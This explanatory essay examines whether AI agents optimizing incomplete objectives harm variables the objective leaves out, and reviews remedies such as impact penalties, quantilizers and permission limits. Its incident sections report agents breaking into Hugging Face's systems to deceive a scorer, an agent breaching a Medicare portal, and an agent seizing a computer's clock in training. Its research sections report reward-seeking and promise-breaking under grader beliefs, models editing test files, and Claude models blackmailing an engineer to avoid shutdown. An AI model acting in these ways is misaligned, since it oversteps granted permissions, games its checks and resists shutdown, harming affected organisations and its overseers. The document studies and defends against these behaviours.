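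The score did not include Hugging Face's security, so in that sense it was an omitted variable. The agents expected to benefit from sacrificing it, as the exchange argument predicts, but they were wrong about the benefit. They weren't trying to damage Hugging Face, and they left most of its systems alone. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so they did not lack information about what people wanted.

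The agents also didn't behave as if each was maximizing only its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks by agreeing to experiments that would gather information for the group. For some, this sacrifice was small, since the agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little working time left or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. METR also found that agents generally tended to help their "peers".

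Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These are 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange of messages the longer they reasoned. This resembles Thaman's finding that models cheat more when honest work is harder, and is some evidence that more persistent optimization leads to more harm.

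The main model's training may be the clearest match with the theory. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it. The reward measured whether the agent finished the task but not whether it stayed within its permissions. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during part of the model's training.

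On July 4, in an earlier round of the same test, heavy activity by other agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages. The agents depended on that service themselves, so the outage was probably an accident rather than an attempt to raise their score.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to use the internet or enter the company's systems. Their permissions were narrow, and they used skill to get past them. The incident therefore shows that counting a capable agent's permissions can lead people to greatly underestimate what it can affect, but it doesn't show that adding permissions causes harm.

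### The Medicare portal

Much less is known about the breach of an Australian government website in June 2026. An OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says no personal information is believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The incident may also have affected three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

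The agent's objective presumably left out the confidentiality of the files, as most objectives would. No public account explains why the agent sought the files. It may have done so to complete its task, to learn about a scorer or for some other reason. These reports also don't describe any variable that went to an extreme.

### How many cases fit the theory?

The table applies the four questions to the experiments and incidents. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the answer.

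| Case | Missing from the objective? | Needed an added tool or permission? | Did the harm raise the score? | Extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, speed near the merge | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Pandemic restrictions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diabetes treatment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| YouTube's watch time | Yes | No | Plausibly | Unknown |
| Unauthorized office changes | Partly | Not tested | No | No |
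| Faked test results | No | Not tested | Yes | Does not apply |
| Transfers over the limit | No | Yes | Completed the request | No |
| Deleted data | Probably | Often | Probably not | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | The agents expected it to | No |
| Medicare portal | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the ten cases gets a clear yes on every question. In three, an agent gave up an omitted variable for a higher score, but all three are simulations that researchers designed to include the flaw. YouTube may be a fourth example of this trade-off. The Hugging Face attack partly fits, because the agents gave up something outside their objective for an expected gain, but attempts to understand and deceive the scorer explain it better than omission alone.

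Error best explains most of the deletions, while the transfers and most of the office changes are best explained by agents ignoring instructions. This doesn't show that language-model agents would keep the backups if deleting them lowered the bill. The office tasks gave agents no reward for their side effects, and the transfer experiment stated the rule it was testing, so both test care and obedience more than the exchange argument.

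The deleted databases are good evidence that write access exposes valuable things to harm, and the simulations are good evidence that a flawed score can direct an agent towards harm. But in none of these cases did an agent receive a new permission and then use it to raise its score by steadily reducing a variable its objective left out.

### Which incidents become public?

Public cases can't show how common each kind of harm is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of times agents worked without causing damage, which is probably enormous. Cyera sells products for protecting data from AI systems, so it has a reason to draw attention to such cases.

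The number of published incidents also depends on who chooses to report. OpenAI published six in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two that it rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The rise in published cases may therefore reflect better searching and a new policy as well as worse behaviour. A developer that searches less carefully or publishes less will appear to have safer agents.

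Governments can also delay disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays in Canberra over the June breach, which Albanese made public in September.

METR, an independent investigator, acknowledges that a harsh report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine the next incident. It says this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Its investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions.

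News coverage favours sudden, complete harm, such as the deletion of a season of television, where the loss is obvious within minutes. A cost-cutting agent that slows a website by half a second, or makes it harder for the company to change suppliers, may never appear in a list of incidents, although it would fit the theory better than most of the deletions that are listed.

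## Do language-model agents optimize an incomplete objective at all?

There may also be few such cases to find. The theorems describe a system that searches for whatever state of the world earns the highest proxy score, and a deployed language model doesn't obviously do that. It is a network that uses fixed weights, set during training, to turn input text into a next action. It learned much of its behaviour from human writing, in which people who run servers keep backups and get into trouble for losing them. So if it is told to cut the cloud bill, it may keep the backups without being asked to.

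If it does, the theorems are still correct but don't apply to this agent, because it stops when it could save more money.

Current models give the objection some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. Agents in the office tasks made unauthorized changes in only about 4 percent of successful runs when the request was clear, but this is weaker support because they had nothing to gain from the changes.

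### Three places where a proxy can act

An incomplete objective can affect an agent through its training, through the user's instruction, or through a score it sees while working.

| Where the proxy acts | In the cloud example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A grader's score for savings found in an invented company's account | Whatever the grader didn't check, which may include backups that no real customer will ever need |
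| The user's instruction | "Cut the bill" | Backups, response speed, test machines |
| A score visible during the work | A cost dashboard that updates after each change | The same variables, and any point at which the director would say "enough" |

The objection is strongest when applied to the instruction, because a model can infer what the director meant. But if a dashboard shows the agent the projected bill after every change, the agent can try something, check the figure and try again. It is then searching for a lower bill even though its weights never change, just as a chess program searches for good moves without changing its code.

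The harness can also do the searching. Suppose it runs the same model 50 times on copies of the cloud account and applies the plan with the lowest bill. If the model deletes the backups in only 2 percent of runs, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 50 plans deletes them. Deleting backups saves money, so that plan has a good chance of being the cheapest. The harness can therefore choose a plan that deletes the backups in more than half of such searches, even though the model rarely produces one.

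The training reward acts much earlier. Reinforcement learning does search for a higher score, because it adjusts the weights to raise the scores that a grader gives the model's attempts at practice tasks. The agent is the result of that search, which ends before the director types an instruction.

### Habits without a goal

An agent need not pursue the reward that shaped it, as Alex Turner argued in his 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target", an early form of the fixed-network objection. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not refer to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example credited to Turner, in which an AI has learned to grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. This AI earns reward for collecting trash, but it wouldn't tip over a bin to create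 more. The office agent may likewise have learned to resize idle servers without acquiring a general aim of reducing bills.

This doesn't make the backups safe, because training can spread a harmful habit without giving the agent a goal. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

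change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is a trait of the model's attempts, *w* is the rate at which training multiplies each attempt, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to multiply faster.

Suppose the model deletes the backups in 10 percent of its attempts at a practice task. Those attempts save more money and earn a reward of 0.9, while the others earn 0.6. If training multiplies each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the share that deletes backups rises by the covariance between deletion and reward (0.027) divided by the average reward (0.63). That is an increase of 4.3 percentage points, to 14.3 percent. After ten such rounds the share is 86.5 percent, whether or not the model knows that there is a reward.

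The trait doesn't have to cause the reward. An agent that skips its checks may finish more practice tasks before time runs out, and training then makes careless deletions more common along with speed. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They trained small language models with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The equation's estimates closely tracked how the traits changed.

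In the equation, the effect of training can also depend on what the model learned from human text. If no attempt ever deletes a backup, the covariance is zero and training has no such behavior to amplify. If the grader gives lower scores to attempts that delete backups, training makes the behavior less common.

A habit is less dangerous than a goal in one respect. An agent that learned during training to delete old backups will probably do so again, but it has no particular reason to turn to supplier contracts once the company gives it email, whereas an agent that pursues the score does. How much danger wider reach adds therefore depends on whether training produces only habits or something closer to the optimizer in the theorems.

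### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

An agent that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without having a concept of reward, and call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

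To measure this, the researchers changed what the model believed OpenAI's grader and leadership prefer. In one imaginary world, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and the leadership prefers single ones. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents about each of these two preferences, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and the researchers trained one copy of the model under study on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the grader has more influence over the model than the leadership does.

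Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might treat the statement as false or as a sign of a test. Giving two parties conflicting preferences also solved a problem from early trials, where a model that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. Following the grader could then look the same as trying to please users.

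The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. These versions had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew from the early stages to the late ones, while the outcomes of conflicts that didn't involve the grader stayed about the same. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

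Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
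| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so it already broke promises and didn't learn to do so from them. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it.

The task included the promise, but the late version behaved as if the promise mattered only when the score included it. This is close to what a high value of Wang and Huang's alignment gap λ describes. A fuller instruction gives limited protection against a model like this. Even if the director mentioned the backups, the agent might sacrifice them if it believed that only the bill counted.

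How far this result extends to other models is uncertain. It comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and a released model gets safety training that these versions lacked. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training recipe extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

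They also cite signs of the same tendency in Anthropic's models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected traces of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model used that representation to score well.

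### Why varied training might favour the score

Developers train models on many kinds of task partly in the hope that good behaviour will carry over to new ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including an unwelcome one, seeking reward.

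Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can earn reward in only ten. Working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can similarly make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

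But working out what the user wants is also useful in every environment, so a variety of environments doesn't by itself favour pleasing the grader over serving the user. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong, for example when it counts the savings but doesn't check the backups. Højmark and colleagues found that training on such mistakes can have a large effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave them two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In one comparison of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

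### Teaching values that carry over

Training can also give a model values that it applies in situations very different from those it was trained on. In fictional scenarios, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it still did such things.

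| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (pieces of words) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

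The advice conversations are the most relevant to omitted variables. The user has the dilemma in these conversations and the AI only talks, yet training on them changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. The model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on imitations of the test scenarios. The quality of the reasons seems to have been essential, since the rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

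In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Like the designer of the box-moving robot, Kutasov and colleagues can't list every situation in advance. Their results suggest that a developer doesn't always have to. But although nearly everyone who writes about blackmail condemns it, few people have written about which of a company's servers keeps its website fast on Friday evenings. An agent with excellent values could still shut that server down because it doesn't know what the server is for.

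Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it left gaps once the models could act. The researchers think the original fault arose because, in those gaps, the models fell back on what they had learned from general text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one scenario, misconduct was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude. So human writing can also teach models bad habits, and the concern a model learns in one setting may not carry over to new tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety exercises helped a little, even though the exercises never required the tools.

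Lindsey (2026), writing seven months later at the same company, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier experiments partly support this, since the most obvious training, on imitations of the test, also generalized poorly. But Kutasov and colleagues ran those experiments on older models, and Anthropic has used their methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's judgement presumably covers models that had the better training. His judgement is a general impression, not a measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that the gains in the table hold for newer agents doing unfamiliar work.

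It is also becoming harder to check whether a model is serving the user or an imagined grader. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less about which one it is serving.

### Long training on narrow scores

Kutasov and colleagues found that the values they had taught survived further reinforcement learning. But that training used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, where the score and the values agree. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

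The rule from the backup example gives a rough idea of what happens when score and values differ. Suppose 99 percent of a model's attempts at first aim at what the user wants and 1 percent aim at what the grader rewards. Every attempt gets a reward of 1, except that those aimed at what the user wants get 0 when the grader is wrong. The table gives the share of attempts that aim at the grader's reward after 100 and 300 rounds of training.

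| Tasks on which the grader is wrong | After 100 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 7% | 81% |
| 5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Real training is more complicated, since both aims can exist in the same model and developers correct faults as they find them. In this simple version, good starting values delay the change but don't prevent it. Preventing it requires a grader that is almost never wrong, or other training that rewards the values directly and often enough to offset the grader's errors.

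Learned concern therefore weakens the argument most when the only incomplete objective is an instruction. A director who tells a current model to cut the bill is relying on what the model has learned about backups, and that may well be enough. The claim that optimization pushes omitted variables to extremes describes most such requests poorly. It fits better when a model has trained for a long time on scores that keep leaving out the same things, or when a harness selects the cheapest of many attempts. In those cases, what the model learned earlier from human writing is much weaker protection.

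Even heavily trained models are not yet the single-minded optimizers that the theorems assume. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". An agent like that wouldn't drive every omitted variable to its minimum, but the backups would still be lost if it deleted them in only one run out of ten.

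## What can protect the variables an objective omits?

A company can protect its backups even from an agent whose objective omits them. The four main ways to do this differ in what someone has to know in advance and in their drawbacks.

| Remedy | What someone has to know | Main cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the omitted variables still | What would happen without the agent, and how heavily to penalize a difference | Useful changes that the penalty also discourages | Small simulated worlds, and a few trials with language models |
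| Update the objective | Which variables matter most at the moment, including the omitted ones | Someone's regular attention | Informal corrections are common, but the formal version exists only as theorems |
| Optimize less | Which ways of doing the task are ordinary and safe | Some of the best results | Mostly theory |
| Narrow the agent's reach | Which actions could do lasting damage | Interruptions, and work the agent can no longer do | Commercial products |

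### Holding the omitted variables still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with an ideal case, in which the robot can somehow leave every omitted variable exactly as it found it. Let *x* stand for the named variables, *y* for the omitted ones and *y*₀ for their starting values. The person gives the robot the proxy

*Û*(*x*) = *U*(*x*, *y*₀),

which is the true utility of a state in which only the named variables have changed. Since only those variables do change, the proxy equals true utility in every state the robot visits, and any gain in one is a gain in the other (Proposition 2).

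In Neth's world, where 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and must keep *y* at 3 can raise *x* to 3.58. This raises true utility from 6 to 6.58, whereas an unrestricted agent would lower it to 4.25. The restriction also rules out some good trades. From (0, 4), the agent can reach a total of only 6, but it could reach 6.64 if it were allowed to give up a little *y*.

The proposition is nearly true by definition, but the word "somehow" leaves the method unspecified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of variables. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the office agent from deleting an idle server, because the instruction doesn't mention idle servers either.

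### Charging for lost options

An impact penalty replaces the ban with a charge. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of

*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′)

at each step. Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference, and β sets the size of the charge. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward is worth the charge. An agent that can walk around a vase at little cost has a reason to do so.

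Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0),

where the sum runs over all *N* possible states *z*. *R*(*s*; *z*) is 0 if the agent can never get from *s* to *z*, and higher the more easily it can. The agent therefore pays for the options it closes off, and nobody has to list vases or backups. Stopping a server costs little because the agent can start it again, but deleting the last copy of a database puts every future state that contains the data out of reach.

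The measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed can penalize each further irreversible change too little. Suppose an agent can permanently delete any of ten files, which gives 1,024 possible states. The first deletion makes half of them unreachable and adds a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. They wanted a measure that penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. By the same arithmetic theirs does, but only about twice as much. It also penalizes temporary harm very little. If the agent slows the website on Friday evening and can restore it on Saturday, almost every state remains reachable, so the penalty is small even though some customers have left.

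### What should the agent's effect be compared with?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three in small grid worlds:

- **The starting state.** In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. An office agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from deleting their own old files.
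- **The state if the agent had never acted.** The agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt that would have broken it. It then put the vase back, so that the world would match the one in which it had done nothing.
- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This version avoids both problems, provided the penalty also looks ahead to delayed effects.

Relative reachability led to the desired behaviour in all three main test worlds with the third baseline. The baseline still depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

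The tests also gave the designers help they wouldn't have in practice. For each world and each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. Nobody can tune β that way for a variable they haven't thought of. The exact measure also requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world.

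### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied a related penalty to a much larger simulation. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could then earn if it pursued a different goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to any increase or decrease in the agent's ability to pursue *n* other goals. The idea is that wrecking a factory makes most goals harder to achieve, including its owner's actual goal.

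They tested this in SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and could disturb fragile green patterns that did not affect its reward. The penalty used only one other goal, which they generated automatically without reference to the green cells.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
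|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green patterns nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for a method given no information about the green patterns, but in every task the agent still did some of the damage. Raising λ made the agent more cautious, until it stopped moving. Training took about a third more computing time. Turner and colleagues also couldn't explain why one extra goal worked better than four or eight, even though earlier research in a smaller world had needed about five. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether the method would protect anything in a company's cloud account.

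### Penalties for language models

Language-model agents don't come with a table of the reward they could earn from other goals. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead use several weaker models to score both each action the agent proposes and a cautious default. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The method raises the penalty's weight after each harmful choice and lowers it slightly after each harmless one, so that over time the rate of harm settles at or below a level the user picks.

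In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. The least thorough fix was the default. For the most thorough one, the model had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of a smaller model judged each fix.

| Method | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
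| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its 5 percent target exactly, but choosing the thorough fix at random 9 percent of the time, and the default otherwise, would also let through about 5 percent of flaws. That random choice would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems, so the overseers' judgement added about two solved problems in 300. The overseers did better in a text adventure game, where one setting cut avoidable ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent of steps with no loss of reward.

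Overman and Bayati note that controlling a long-run rate is a poor way to prevent very rare catastrophes. The method also has to observe harm before it can respond, so a company using it to protect its backups would have to lose some of them first.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that do favours for each other's teams. In cases designed so that a favour could hurt an absent team, the penalty cut the harmful share from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced all favours from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount. This penalty specified the harm it was meant to prevent, so it is less general than the two earlier ones. The researchers also gave agents an automatic report of any errors their last edits had caused elsewhere, which seemed to help them keep doing favours in safer ways.

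### Updating the objective

A person who can't name every variable at once can still correct the objective as the world changes. In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person looks at the world at regular intervals and can then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Checking alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted variable for a tiny gain in a named one. Against the worst possible robot, the best policy is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing (Proposition 3).

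They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which changes no more than it has to. It never moves to a state if another feasible state would score at least as high on the proxy while keeping at least one variable closer to its starting value and none further from it. Such a robot may still delete a backup, but only if the saving goes towards the bill.

Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing which variables to name in the objective. If the person names the most sensitive variables, those on which a unit of budget does the most good, and every omitted variable is strictly less sensitive, then any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This is because the robot is moving resources from variables where they do less good to variables where they do more. The theorem assumes diminishing returns, and it holds only near the current state because sensitivities change as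 the robot works.

Suppose an agent in Neth's world starts at (2, 4). A unit of budget does four times as much good spent on *x* as on *y*, so the person names *x*. The agent then raises *x* by half a unit a day for as long as it can.

| Day | *x* | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.84 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.12 | 6.62 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
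| 5 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Someone who checks daily will see on day 3 that *y* has become the more sensitive variable and can name *y* instead, while someone who checks weekly will find the world worse than it was at the start. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the distance the robot can cover at top speed between two checks is too short to take it outside the region where Theorem 3 holds.

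### Combining updates with stillness

Neither remedy described so far is guaranteed to reach the best state. Proposition 5 combines them. At each check, the person names only the most and the least sensitive variables, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. Moving resources from the less sensitive variable to the more sensitive one raises true utility. The process can settle only when all the sensitivities are equal, which is the best feasible state if returns are diminishing.

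The recommendation system from the earlier example shows how quickly this can work. Revenue and engagement quality each start at 2, and diversity and well-being each start at 6. In the first round, the person names revenue and diversity, and the robot brings both to 5.48. In the second, it brings engagement quality and well-being to 4.47. Two more rounds bring all four variables to 5. Over the four rounds, true utility rises from 16 to 18.95, 19.90, 19.95 and 20, the maximum. Under the fixed proxy for revenue and engagement quality, it ended at 14.14.

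To apply the rule, however, the person has to compare the sensitivities of all the variables, including the omitted ones. In the model, a person omits variables because they can tell the robot only so much at one time. This fits a designer who knows that community well-being matters but can't put it in the score, not a finance director who has never heard of the test machines.

### Can people keep up?

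Some changes are slow enough for this kind of correction. If an agent gradually makes the company more dependent on one supplier, a quarterly review might catch it. But the agent in the PocketOS case reportedly deleted a database in nine seconds, and no realistic schedule of checks would have caught that in time. A deletion can also carry the world outside the safe region in a single step, and a missing backup causes no symptoms until somebody needs it.

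Alternatively, the agent can stop and wait for approval before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. At one point in each session, the company replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

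The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But real users also approve 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A director might therefore protect the backups better by reading one plan that lists every proposed deletion than by approving the deletions one at a time.

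### Optimizing less

An agent that searches less hard for savings is less likely to find the plan that deletes the backups. Goldilocks' Law shows that some limited amount of optimization can help, but not how much is safe. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the AI safety organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), designed the quantilizer, which has a more usable bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent.

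In the earlier cloud example, 9.9 percent of the agent's ordinary plans remove only waste and 0.1 percent remove the backups as well. With the same savings and losses as before, a quantilizer gets these results:

| The agent picks at random from | Chance of losing the backups | Average saving ($ thousand) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 6.01 | 5.4 |
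| The top 1% | 10% | 6.10 | 0.4 |
| The top 0.1% | 100% | 7.00 | −50.0 |

Taylor proves that picking from the top 10 percent can raise expected harm to at most ten times its level under the ordinary distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent to at most a hundred times. The bound covers any kind of harm, including harms nobody thought to name, which makes quantilizers attractive for protecting omitted variables. Cross and colleagues also recommend such designs, because the catastrophic proxies they describe cause damage only under strong optimization.

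The bound is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it starts from. If one plan in ten already deletes the backups, an agent that picks from the top 10 percent of plans may delete them every time. Risk also grows with repetition. If each task carries a 1 percent risk of loss, the chance of at least one loss in 100 tasks is 63 percent. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

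How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in a newsletter discussion at Forethought, a research organisation. But a harness could imitate one without training by choosing at random among the five cheapest of its 50 plans instead of taking the cheapest. In the earlier example, where the model deletes the backups in 2 percent of its runs, this would cut the risk of losing them from as much as 64 percent to about 20 percent, which is still too high for a customer database.

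Another way to limit optimization is to let the agent give up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) adds a "quit" action for agents to use when they can't proceed safely. It tests the idea with simulated tools, and according to its subtitle, selective quitting makes agents safer. The approach depends on the agent recognizing the danger.

### Narrowing the reach

Permissions directly affect the floors in the formal model. If the company revokes the agent's permission to delete backups, the floor for backups rises to the number that exist now. If the floors of all the omitted variables are at today's values, and the proxy is the one in Proposition 2, the final state in Theorem 1 is at least as good as the present one. The agent can still add backups, which a ban on all change would prevent.

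Restricting access is the only one of the four remedies that doesn't require the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent can't bypass the restriction. But it works only for variables that an access system can lock. A storage service can block deletions, but it has no setting for how long customers wait. Requiring a minimum number of servers is a rough substitute. A restriction can also be too strict, since an agent that can't delete any storage can't remove the storage being wasted.

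*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes two systems that apply this idea to individual actions. Progent gives each tool call the least privilege it needs, and POLAR blocks calls that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but harnesses aren't required to use the labels.

Telling an agent to be careful protects a variable less well than locking it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the office agents acted without asking in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous cases despite their instructions, and even the best model did so in 20 percent.

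Making actions reversible restricts an agent less than forbidding them. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because version control keeps the old versions and a person can review the changes later. A company could protect its backups in the same way by having its storage service keep deleted copies for 30 days. It would pay for the extra storage, but the director would have weeks rather than seconds to notice the mistake.

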